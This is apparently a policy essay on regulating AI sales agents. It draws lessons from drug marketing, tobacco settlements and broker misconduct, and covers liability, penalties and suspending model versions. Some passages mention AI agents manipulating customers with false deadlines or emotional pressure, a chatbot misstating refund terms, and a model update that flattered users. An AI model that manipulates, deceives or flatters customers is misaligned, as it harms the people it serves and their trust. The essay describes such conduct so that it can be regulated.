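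Before hospitals adopted the policies, a drug promoted by representatives averaged 19.3% of prescriptions in its class. The policies were associated with a fall of 1.67 percentage points, nearly 9% of that share, while drugs without such promotion gained 0.84 points. Hospitals did not adopt the policies at random, but the comparison group rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that prescribing was changing in the same way everywhere.

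The details of the policy seemed to matter. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the eleven centres that restricted gifts, limited representatives' access and had a way to enforce the rules, but at only one of the eight centres that lacked at least one of these elements. Rea (2017), in *Restricting Pharmaceutical Reps’ Marketing Tactics Changes Physician Prescribing Behavior*, quotes Larkin as saying that no centre banned visits completely and that the most common rule was a ban on meals and other small gifts. A partial restriction can therefore have an effect if it removes something that made the sales pitch work.

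*Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, a systematic review, found that doctors adopted new medicines more slowly where access or marketing was restricted. Slower adoption harms patients if the new drug is better and saves money if it isn't. Companies also have other ways to reach doctors, and *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions* describes a move towards combining sales visits with digital promotion.

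### What American free speech law allows

A hospital can set rules for visitors to its own building, but a US government that restricts advertising has to satisfy the First Amendment. Courts generally use a test from *Central Hudson* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on promotional advertising by electricity companies. It has four parts:

1. The speech must concern something lawful and not be misleading. Otherwise it has no protection.
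2. The government must have a substantial interest in restricting it.
3. The restriction must directly advance that interest.
4. The restriction must not go further than necessary.

New York's ban had a good purpose, saving energy, but it failed the fourth part of the test because it also covered advertisements for efficient appliances. Massachusetts's ban on outdoor advertising for cigars and smokeless tobacco within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds failed the same part. In 2001 the Supreme Court found that the ban would cover about 90% of some cities. The 1998 settlement avoided this problem because the cigarette companies had agreed to its limits.

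*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) is the most relevant case on selling based on personal data. Pharmacies sold records of what each doctor prescribed, and drug representatives used them to choose whom to visit and what to say. Vermont barred the use of these records for marketing unless the doctor consented. The Supreme Court struck the law down 6–3 because it singled out one kind of speaker, whose message Vermont disliked, while researchers and the state's own educators could still use the same data. The Court suggested that a general privacy law with only a few narrow exceptions would have been easier to defend.

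In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of a sales representative who had promoted a narcolepsy drug for unapproved uses. Doctors may legally prescribe drugs for such uses, and the court held that the government could not prosecute him merely for promoting them truthfully. The ruling binds only courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and it does not protect false or misleading claims.

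### Is an AI agent's output speech?

The Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment protects what an AI system writes. In the best-known case, a mother sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son had long conversations with its chatbot and died by suicide. The company argued that the chatbot's messages were protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that stage that the messages were speech, though she let the company rely on its users' right to receive information. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

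Whether a sales agent's output counts as speech may matter less than it seems, because even then a sales pitch is commercial speech, and the government can ban misleading commercial speech. A pitch that is true but manipulative is a harder case, as when the bank agent brings up a customer's dead father. Rules about an agent's actions, such as when it may take a payment, should be safer from legal challenge than rules about what it may write.

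Letting users decide is probably safer still. In 2004 a federal appeals court upheld the national Do Not Call list, partly because it blocks sales calls only to people who have signed up. An AI equivalent would be a setting that turns off all paid recommendations. An auditor could test it by turning it on, swapping the sponsors and checking whether the recommendations change. Sellers would respond by making the setting hard to find or offering discounts to people who leave it off.

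European courts let governments restrict advertising more than US courts do. The EU protects freedom of expression too, but in 2006 its top court upheld a ban on tobacco advertising in newspapers, on the radio and online. The EU also bans advertising prescription drugs to the public, which US law allows.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI outright. To prove a breach, an authority has to show four things:

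- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban covers a system that has this effect, even if distorting behaviour was not the objective. A separate ban, with the same harm threshold, covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

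The AI Act's threshold of significant harm excludes a lot of ordinary selling. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that many philosophers consider manipulation wrong in itself because it bypasses a person's judgement, but the Act does not go that far. An agent that manipulates a customer into paying €30 too much for a mattress has probably not harmed her significantly. If it does this to a million customers, they lose €30 million between them. The Act mentions harm to groups, but it is unsettled whether many small losses add up to significant harm. The EU's older law on unfair commercial practices has no such threshold, so it is a better fit for small losses.

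To recognise a breach, investigators would need transcripts to show the technique and an experiment, like the one with sponsored books, to show whether it changes decisions. Even a change as large as the one in that experiment does not prove that the technique impaired people's ability to decide, since good arguments change decisions too.

If the ban worked, sellers would probably switch to telling selective truths. An agent could drop the false deadlines and emotional pressure but not mention the cheaper product. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that rational persuasion can also do harm when the listener lacks important information. Article 5 may not cover this kind of omission, so it can't replace a duty to compare products.

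### Selling with what users confide

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a shop. In November 2024, Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* described Microsoft's plan for a Copilot advertising feature that would use the whole conversation instead of just the latest message. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to personalise advertisements, though it excluded subjects such as health and religion and, at first, the EU and Britain.

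The narrowest limit would ban the use of sensitive subjects for selling. A broader one would let an agent use what a user confides only to help with her request, not to choose or word a paid recommendation. The broader rule is better because a list of sensitive subjects would leave out many revealing remarks. A ban on using health data, for example, would not cover "My sister has stopped speaking to me," which could help an agent work out when a user is lonely.

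In the United States, *Sorrell* is an obstacle to both. A law that let companies use conversations for research and product design, and banned only marketing, would closely resemble Vermont's. Legislators would have a stronger case if they limited every use of these conversations, with a few exceptions such as security and legal duties. The EU already requires explicit consent, or another specific legal ground, for using data about health, religion or sexuality. But ticking a box can be enough to give consent, as the RTM case showed in Britain.

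Auditors could detect a breach with paired test accounts. Suppose they tell the AI agent about a divorce on 1,000 accounts and not on another 1,000. Two weeks later, they ask the same question about managing money on all of them. If the agent offers a sponsor's loan to 12% of the first group and 8% of the second, the gap of four percentage points exceeds the margin of error of about 2.6 points.

If a rule barred a company from using old conversations, the company would rely more on the current one. It could have the agent ask, "What's worrying you most about money?" just before making a recommendation. A good adviser asks the same question, so banning it would make the advice worse. The rule would instead have to restrict how the agent uses the answer. The company could also buy similar information from data brokers, which a rule on conversations alone would not cover.

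### Children and people in distress

The tobacco companies' promise not to target young people was hard to enforce because it depended on what a company intended. Researchers used a measurable definition, counting magazines with at least 15% young readers or at least two million young readers. Spending on advertisements in those magazines for the three brands most popular with young people rose from $58.5 million in 1998 to $67.4 million in 1999, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Trends in Tobacco Industry Marketing*. Most of the companies cut back after state attorneys general accused them of breaking the settlement, but R. J. Reynolds did so only after losing in court.

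The argument continues over vaping. Lim (2026), in *Vape critics accuse RJ Reynolds of marketing to kids*, reports that an RJ Reynolds subsidiary has been promoting fruit-flavoured vaping pods with colourful, scented mailers.

One measurable rule for AI agents would ban paid recommendations to users under 18. EU law already bars online platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling. Testers could pose as teenagers who mention school and exams, and count the paid recommendations they receive. But the deployer has to estimate each user's age and will make mistakes. If 100,000 teenagers use an agent and its age check catches 90% of them, 10,000 still see paid recommendations. Sellers could also turn to influencers or to agents built for parents or families, so the ban should apply whenever a child uses an agent, however the product is labelled.

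A ban on selling to people in distress is harder to define. The simplest version would forbid paid recommendations in any conversation in which the user mentions something like a bereavement, an eviction or thoughts of suicide. Compliance would be easy to check with test conversations, but the agent could wait and make its pitch the next day. To prevent that, the deployer would have to keep a record of the user's distress, and a privacy rule should keep such records away from its sales team. A reasonable compromise is to store only the date when the agent may next sell to that user, not the reason for the wait.

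### Making the agent wait

An agent that can pay as well as persuade removes the pause between wanting something and buying it. A law could restore that pause, for example by requiring an agent that recommends a loan to wait 24 hours before completing the application. Breaches would be easy to detect, because software could compare the logged times of the recommendation and the transaction for every purchase.

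A one-day wait is probably too short for the persuasion to wear off, since much of the effect in the social media experiment by Velez and colleagues lasted for weeks. The wait would help mainly by giving the customer time to compare prices or talk to somebody. It would help more if she also found out who had paid for the recommendation, since some people in the book experiment gave up their book once they learned which ones were sponsored.

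Sellers would have several ways to get round a 24-hour wait on purchases above a set limit. An agent could split a $900 purchase into three of $300 to stay below the limit, or ask customers for permission to skip the wait when they first sign up. It could also send reminders during the wait that the offer is about to end. The rule should therefore count related purchases together, invalidate permission given in advance, and require sellers to hold the price and send no sales messages during the wait.

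Waiting also hurts someone whose rent is due tomorrow, and it would be pointless for a purchase like detergent. It makes most sense for loans, investments, gambling deposits and long subscriptions. For smaller purchases, a cancellation right is enough if the agent has to cancel as easily as it buys. Since June 2026, EU law has required sellers to offer an online withdrawal function for contracts made on their websites and apps. A buying agent could presumably use this function too.

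### The right to reach a human

From 1 January 2027, companies in California with more than $500 million in revenue will have 15 minutes to connect a customer using automated service with a person or book a call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Each violation can bring a fine of up to $5,000. Since June 2026, EU customers who buy financial services online have had a right to human help when the seller uses a tool such as a chatbot.

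Testers can time this. They should also check whether the person who answers can do anything, such as cancel an order or explain a recommendation, because a company could meet the deadline with staff who only read out what the AI has written. Companies have a reason to save money on staff. Large British gambling operators made 32% more safety contacts with online customers in early 2026 than a year earlier, most of them automated, while direct contacts fell by 9%.

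A human salesperson could take over the persuasion from the agent. A customer who asks for a person because she distrusts the agent may reach a salesperson who works on commission and can read everything she has just told the agent. She would be better off with someone who earns nothing from the sale and sees her earlier conversation only if she agrees.

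## Liability, licences and penalties

A ban or a duty changes little if breaking it is still profitable for the seller. The four industries have tried to hold several parties responsible for a bad sale, including the firm, the person who made the sale and that person's managers.

### Who answers for a sale

Under ordinary agency law, a firm is generally liable for what its salespeople tell customers in the course of their work, even if it told them not to say it. This lets the customer claim from someone with money and gives the firm a reason to supervise its salespeople. Similarly, when small firms sell investments under a larger firm's authorisation, British law requires the larger firm to accept responsibility in writing for the business it lets them do.

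The FDA has stretched this principle in drug promotion. *2025 Year in Review* (2026), a survey by the law firm King & Spalding, describes two FDA warning letters about an Oprah Winfrey special on weight loss. The programme featured executives from Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk, and medical consultants the companies had funded. The companies had not sponsored the programme and the consultants seemed to be speaking for themselves, but the FDA attributed the consultants' statements to the companies. King & Spalding sees this as a drastic change of policy.

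Some individuals also hold licences that they can lose. American brokers must pass exams and register with FINRA, which can suspend or bar them. FINRA's public BrokerCheck website lists their disciplinary cases and customer disputes. In British gambling, casino dealers need a personal licence from the Gambling Commission, as do the people who run functions such as marketing and compliance, except at small operators.

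Outsiders rarely see how a company plans its sales, so US law offers insiders money to report misconduct. Someone who exposes fraud against a government programme can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed 26 whistleblowers in drug cases for a 2010 article, and 18 of the 22 who were company insiders said they had first tried to fix the problem internally.

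### Brokers with a record

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used BrokerCheck to follow all 1.2 million people registered as US financial advisers between 2005 and 2015. They counted six of FINRA's 23 categories of entries on an adviser's record as misconduct, including criminal convictions, regulators' rulings and customer disputes that ended in a settlement. About 7% of advisers had at least one such entry. The median settlement was $40,000.

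Bad luck cannot explain how often advisers reoffend. Among registered advisers with a record, 27% had more than one offence (the paper's abstract gives about a third), while chance alone would produce about 2%. In any given year, 0.6% of advisers commit a new offence. The rate is 11% in the year after an offence and still 1.5% nine years later. Some firms settle weak complaints to save legal costs, so a few advisers with a record may have done nothing wrong.

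Employers punish misconduct by financial advisers. About 48% of offenders leave their firm within a year, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of those who lose their jobs find another in the industry within a year, so nearly three-quarters of offenders are still advising customers. Those who are rehired tend to join firms that already employ more people with misconduct records and are less likely to dismiss them for a new offence.

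All of this is on a free public website, but publishing it has not driven these advisers out. In *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct*, Matvos and Seru (2019) suggest that many customers do not know the records exist or cannot interpret them. Misconduct is more common at firms with ordinary retail customers, and in counties with more elderly and less educated people. The records are also incomplete, because brokers can ask to have complaints removed. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob found that brokers who had complaints removed were about three times as likely as the average broker to offend again.

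This evidence suggests that a public record protects customers only if somebody acts on it, and that the regulator or the employer should do so. It doesn't prove that licensing is useless, because there is no unlicensed group to compare with.

### The price of getting caught

Suppose an illegal sales practice earns a company $500 million, and the chance of detection is 25%. The expected penalty is a quarter of the actual one, so the practice pays unless the penalty is above

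$500 million ÷ 0.25 = $2 billion

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to cancel a $500 million gain |
|---|---|
| 10% | $5 billion |
| 25% | $2 billion |
| 50% | $1 billion |
| 80% | $625 million |

Delay raises these figures. If the company pays nine years later and could have earned 8% a year on the money, the $2 billion has to become $4 billion.

A nine-year delay between misconduct and penalty is realistic. GlaxoSmithKline promoted the antidepressant Paxil for children until 2003 and settled in 2012, according to the Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*. The settlement was the largest for health care fraud in US history at that time. About $1.8 billion of it related to unapproved uses and kickbacks for nine drugs, an average of $200 million per drug. If the chance of detection were 25%, the expected penalty would be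 $50 million per drug, which would deter only practices that earn less than that. This is a rough estimate, because nobody knows the real chance of detection or how much of these drugs' sales came from illegal promotion.

Other large settlements look similar. Pfizer's $2.3 billion settlement in 2009 equalled less than three weeks of its sales, according to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*, and the company had already signed three integrity agreements. The guilty plea came from a subsidiary that, CNN reported, had never sold a pill, so Pfizer itself could keep selling to Medicare. *Harmful Marketing* cites estimates that Merck made at least $2 billion from the painkiller Vioxx after paying all its penalties and settlements, and that the Sackler family kept at least $4 billion from OxyContin.

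Eli Lilly agreed in 2009 to pay about $1.4 billion over its marketing of the antipsychotic olanzapine, which brought in nearly $5 billion a year. *The effect of federal and state off-label marketing investigations on drug prescribing* found no major fall in prescribing for unapproved uses afterwards. The study's explanation is that Lilly's marketing may have continued. The marketing may instead have stopped while doctors kept prescribing out of habit, in which case the penalty changed the company's behaviour but came too late to protect patients.

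These cases cannot show how many other companies behaved better because they saw what happened to GlaxoSmithKline. But the arithmetic suggests that regulators should put more effort into detection, since doubling the chance of detection raises the expected penalty as much as doubling the fine and doesn't need a court's approval.

Penalties could also fall on the people who made the decision, who have often left by the time the company pays. GlaxoSmithKline's agreement required a pay scheme that let the company take back bonuses from executives, including those who had left, if they or their subordinates committed significant misconduct.

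### What the tobacco companies had to publish

Smokers began suing American cigarette companies in 1954, and for four decades the companies paid no damages. In 1994, thousands of pages from the files of Brown & Williamson leaked, and states began to sue. Minnesota's lawyers spent years fighting for access to internal records, including many that the companies called confidential legal advice. The state's settlement in May 1998 opened more than 30 million pages to the public, and the national settlement that November required the companies to put their documents online. A library at the University of California, San Francisco, now holds over 14 million documents.

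The files showed that a Brown & Williamson lawyer had written in 1963 that the company was in the business of selling an addictive drug. In a 1969 memo, the company described its strategy towards the scientific evidence with the words "Doubt is our product". Yet in 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a law designed to fight organised crime. It wanted them to hand over $280 billion in past profits, but an appeals court ruled this out in 2005. Judge Gladys Kessler found in 2006, drawing heavily on the companies' internal documents, that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public. She ordered them to publish corrective statements on five subjects, including addiction and second-hand smoke.

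The companies then argued about the wording for 11 years. The statements first appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017, on cigarette packs a year later, and in shops from 2023 to 2025. Between the ruling and the first statement, the share of American adults who smoked fell from about 21% to 14%, so the correction came too late for many people the companies had misled.

The documents had more effect than the statements. Kessler drew her evidence from them, and researchers used them in hundreds of articles on how the companies designed cigarettes and chose whom to target. Congress cited her findings in the 2009 law that gave the FDA authority over tobacco.

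For an AI company, the equivalent files would be its sales experiments, the definitions of its training rewards and staff messages about them, none of which appear in a conversation log. Regulators could require companies to keep these records from the start, so that nobody has to spend years in court to find out whether they exist.

### A regulator with 70 employees

Filings to the FDA's drug promotion office have grown faster than its staff. In a letter to the agency, Senator Dick Durbin (2025) wrote that drug companies submitted 78,696 promotional items in 2012 and 149,516 in 2024. The office had about 70 employees, not all of them reviewers. Even if they all did nothing but read filings, each would have to read almost ten a day. In spring 2025 the government laid off some of the staff, reportedly including an entire division.

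Enforcement surged on 9 September 2025, when President Trump ordered action on misleading drug advertisements and the FDA announced about 100 cease-and-desist letters and thousands of general warnings. According to King & Spalding, only five of that year's 74 letters to manufacturers came before that day, and eMarketer finds that 61 were dated 9 September. Counts that include pharmacies and online sellers exceed 200.

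The pace soon dropped. The FDA posted ten letters in the first quarter of 2026, according to Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026), and Covington lists ten more in the second quarter, or about one every nine days. That is still more letters in half a year than in the last three years of the Biden administration, according to Global Relay's *FDA maintains aggressive pace on drug-ad enforcement in 2026*. But even the 74 letters of 2025 amount to about one for every 2,000 items that companies file in a year.

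The FDA announced that it was using AI to find and review advertisements. Mondaq's *HHS and FDA Attempt to Crackdown on Deceptive DTC Rx Drug Advertising* points out that the agency gave no details of the methods or of how they differ from its earlier monitoring. Levy (2025), in *FDA’s Crackdown on Deceptive Ads*, doubts that software can replace the experienced staff who had just lost their jobs. Software can read 150,000 items, but if it flagged 5% of them, people would still have to judge 7,500, and the agency has to be able to defend every letter it sends.

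It is unclear whether the letters change much. Levy and Koblitz (2026), in *OPDP Issues Its 20th and 21st Untitled Letters for 2026 (yawn)*, wonder whether sending so many has weakened their effect. They suspect the FDA of looking for minor faults to keep its letter count up, citing a video for an inhaled antibiotic that had apparently been in use since 2022. Their blog belongs to a law firm that advises drug companies, and the example could also mean that a video the FDA considers misleading ran for four years. The FDA Law Blog's *Bipartisan Push for FDA “Pre-Review” of DTC Drug Ads* reports that Senators Durbin and Marshall argued in March 2026 that misleading advertisements were still everywhere despite more than 100 letters. They asked the FDA to review some advertisements before they air.

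AI agents will make this workload much larger. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects the FDA to extend its oversight to chatbots (*FDA targets direct to consumer prescription drug advertising*), and a single chatbot could produce 150,000 messages about medicines in a morning.

### When an industry polices itself

Governments that are short of staff often let an industry run its own code of conduct. Rival companies know the products well enough to make expert complaints, and an industry body can decide a case much faster than a court, but the penalties tend to be tiny.

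*Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion in the United Kingdom* looked at British and Swedish cases from 2004 to 2012. The charges British companies paid for breaking the code averaged about 0.005% of their sales, or £5,000 for every £100 million. Many companies offended repeatedly, and some ignored rulings they had promised to follow. The study gives the promotion of Levitra, an erectile dysfunction drug, as a particularly clear example.

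Raising small fines may not reduce violations. *Misleading Advertising for Antidepressants in Sweden* reports that the industry's standard fine rose from €1,100 to between €4,500 and €15,800, depending on the offence, but the number of rulings against companies did not fall. Stricter monitoring could have hidden an improvement by catching more violations, but there is little reason to expect an improvement, because fines for misleading antidepressant advertisements came to 0.009% of sales from 1994 to 2003.

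The trade association can suspend or expel a member for serious breaches of the British code. In March 2023 it suspended Novo Nordisk for two years. The company had paid for weight-management courses that a training provider offered to health professionals on LinkedIn. The courses favoured its drug Saxenda, and the advertisements did not make the company's role clear. The code body treated this as disguised promotion on a large scale. The suspension was a public embarrassment, but a company does not need to belong to the association to sell medicines, and Novo Nordisk launched its next weight-loss drug, Wegovy, in Britain six months into the suspension.

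An advertising code for AI companies would probably have the same weakness, unless a regulator could take over serious cases and fine companies in proportion to what they earned.

### Cases against AI sellers

The best-known case about a chatbot's false statement is still a 2024 ruling against Air Canada by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot wrongly replied that a passenger could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The tribunal summarised the airline's defence as, in effect, a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this defence and awarded Moffatt C$812, including fees and interest.

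The principle is sound, but it would not deter a large company. If a chatbot misinformed 10,000 passengers and each overpaid by C$650, the airline would gain C$6.5 million. If 100 of them each brought a claim and won C$812, it would pay back about C$81,000. To deter the airline, someone would have to bring a case on behalf of all the affected passengers.

American agencies have begun to sue AI sellers, though mostly over how they advertised their technology. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer, and the company paid $193,000 in a settlement that became final in 2025. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which sold software for automated sales calls, alleging that some small businesses had lost up to $250,000 after the company exaggerated what they would earn. These cases apply the ordinary requirement that companies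 have evidence for their claims to statements people made about an AI product. They do not settle how the FTC would treat a false claim that an AI agent made up during a sale.

States are also applying existing consumer protection laws to AI. Texas settled in 2024 with Pieces Technologies, which had advertised a very low error rate for a tool that summarises hospital records. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reports that states are focusing particularly on products that act as substitutes for licensed professionals, with Pennsylvania's action against Character.AI as the leading example. The same approach could apply to chatbots that give financial advice without a licence.

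Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not settle how several companies should divide the damages.

### Developer, deployer and sponsor

Suppose a travel site's agent tells a customer that a hotel room is refundable when it is not. The customer should not have to work out which company caused the problem. The simplest rule is that the deployer, here the travel site, compensates her, as a brokerage does, and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault.

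| Cause | Who should bear the final cost |
|---|---|
| The travel site's system prompt told the agent to describe all rooms as refundable | Deployer |
| The hotel chain supplied the wrong terms | Sponsor, and the deployer too if a simple check would have caught it |
| The hotel chain paid extra for every customer who did not ask about refunds | Sponsor and deployer |
| A model update made the agent invent refund terms | Developer, if its own tests showed the fault or should have; otherwise the deployer |

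The last row will cause the most argument. Developers cannot foresee every use of a general model, and the FTC has recently become more cautious about blaming them. In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. But a deployer that rents a model cannot inspect its training, and a rule that made deployers liable for every fault would give developers no reason to fix any. The law could at least require developers to tell deployers about known faults, and to pay for the harm if they don't.

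The sponsor's share of responsibility should depend on what it supplied and what it paid for. The FDA's broader position on the Oprah Winfrey special could make a drug company responsible for anything a chatbot wrote about its product, if the company had paid the chatbot's operator for something. That seems too broad, because the company could not see or correct most of those conversations.

Many deployers will be too small to pay for a widespread fault. Regulators could require them to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to ask for test results before covering an agent.

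European law fills only part of the gap. New EU rules on defective products cover software, including AI, that goes on sale after 9 December 2026, and customers will not have to prove that the maker was careless. But the rules cover only injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone who lost money by taking out a bad loan on an agent's advice would have to claim under another law.

Whistleblowers matter more here than in most industries because outsiders can barely see what an AI agent is rewarded for in training. California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects employees who report catastrophic risks, which would not normally include training an agent to meet a sales target. A scheme that pays whistleblowers, like the SEC's, would give engineers a good reason to report a "helpfulness" score that actually measures sales.

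### Taking a version off the market

The threat of losing a job can deter a broker but not a model, and a fine does not change how an existing version of the model answers the next customer. Penalties can only work by influencing the people who train, configure and approve it. If a named manager has signed off on an agent's configuration, a regulator could take away that person's licence, as in gambling, or bonus, as at GlaxoSmithKline.

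A faulty version of an agent can also mislead people much faster than a human seller. A broker who meets 1,000 customers a year and misleads one in ten misleads 100 people a year. An agent with 100,000 conversations a day and a violation rate of only 1% misleads 1,000 people a day, or 42,000 if the fault takes six weeks to discover. A fine of $5,000 per violation would come to $210 million, which might be far too high if the agent misdescribed kettles and too low if it misdescribed pensions. Basing the fine on the company's gain and the chance of detection would make more sense. Good logs make detection more likely, so a smaller fine can remove the expected gain. If the chance of detection is 80%, a fine of 1.25 times the gain is enough.

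Suspending a version of an agent is probably the nearest equivalent to revoking a licence. If outside tests or logs show that an agent breaks a rule too often, the regulator would order the deployer to return to the last approved configuration or, if there isn't one, to an ordinary search page or human staff. Companies can already withdraw a version quickly. OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, within days of release, because it flattered users too much. Regulators have some precedent for such orders. In 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after its system wrongly identified customers as shoplifters.

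Unlike a fine, suspension stops the harm at once and costs the company more the more its agent sells. A company whose agent earns $2 million a day would lose $60 million in a 30-day suspension. It would feel that loss immediately, whereas GlaxoSmithKline paid nine years after it stopped promoting Paxil for children.

A suspended version could return to the market, as dismissed brokers do. Another deployer might rent the same model, or the developer might retrain it slightly and give it a new version number. Regulators would therefore need a public register of each configuration's violations and the model it came from. This should be more informative than a broker's record, because an unchanged version with the same prompt and similar customers will keep breaking the rule at about the same rate. After an update, the record could be badly out of date, so the new version should have to pass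 the test that the old one failed.

The suspension should usually cover one use rather than the whole model. A model that misleads borrowers may be good at recommending books, and thousands of deployers may depend on it. The regulator would also have to check that the older version is safer, since it may have faults that the update fixed.

The order would be hardest to apply to models that anyone can download. The developer cannot withdraw copies already on other companies' computers, so the order would have to bind every deployer that uses the model to sell. Some of these deployers will be small, abroad or unknown to the regulator.
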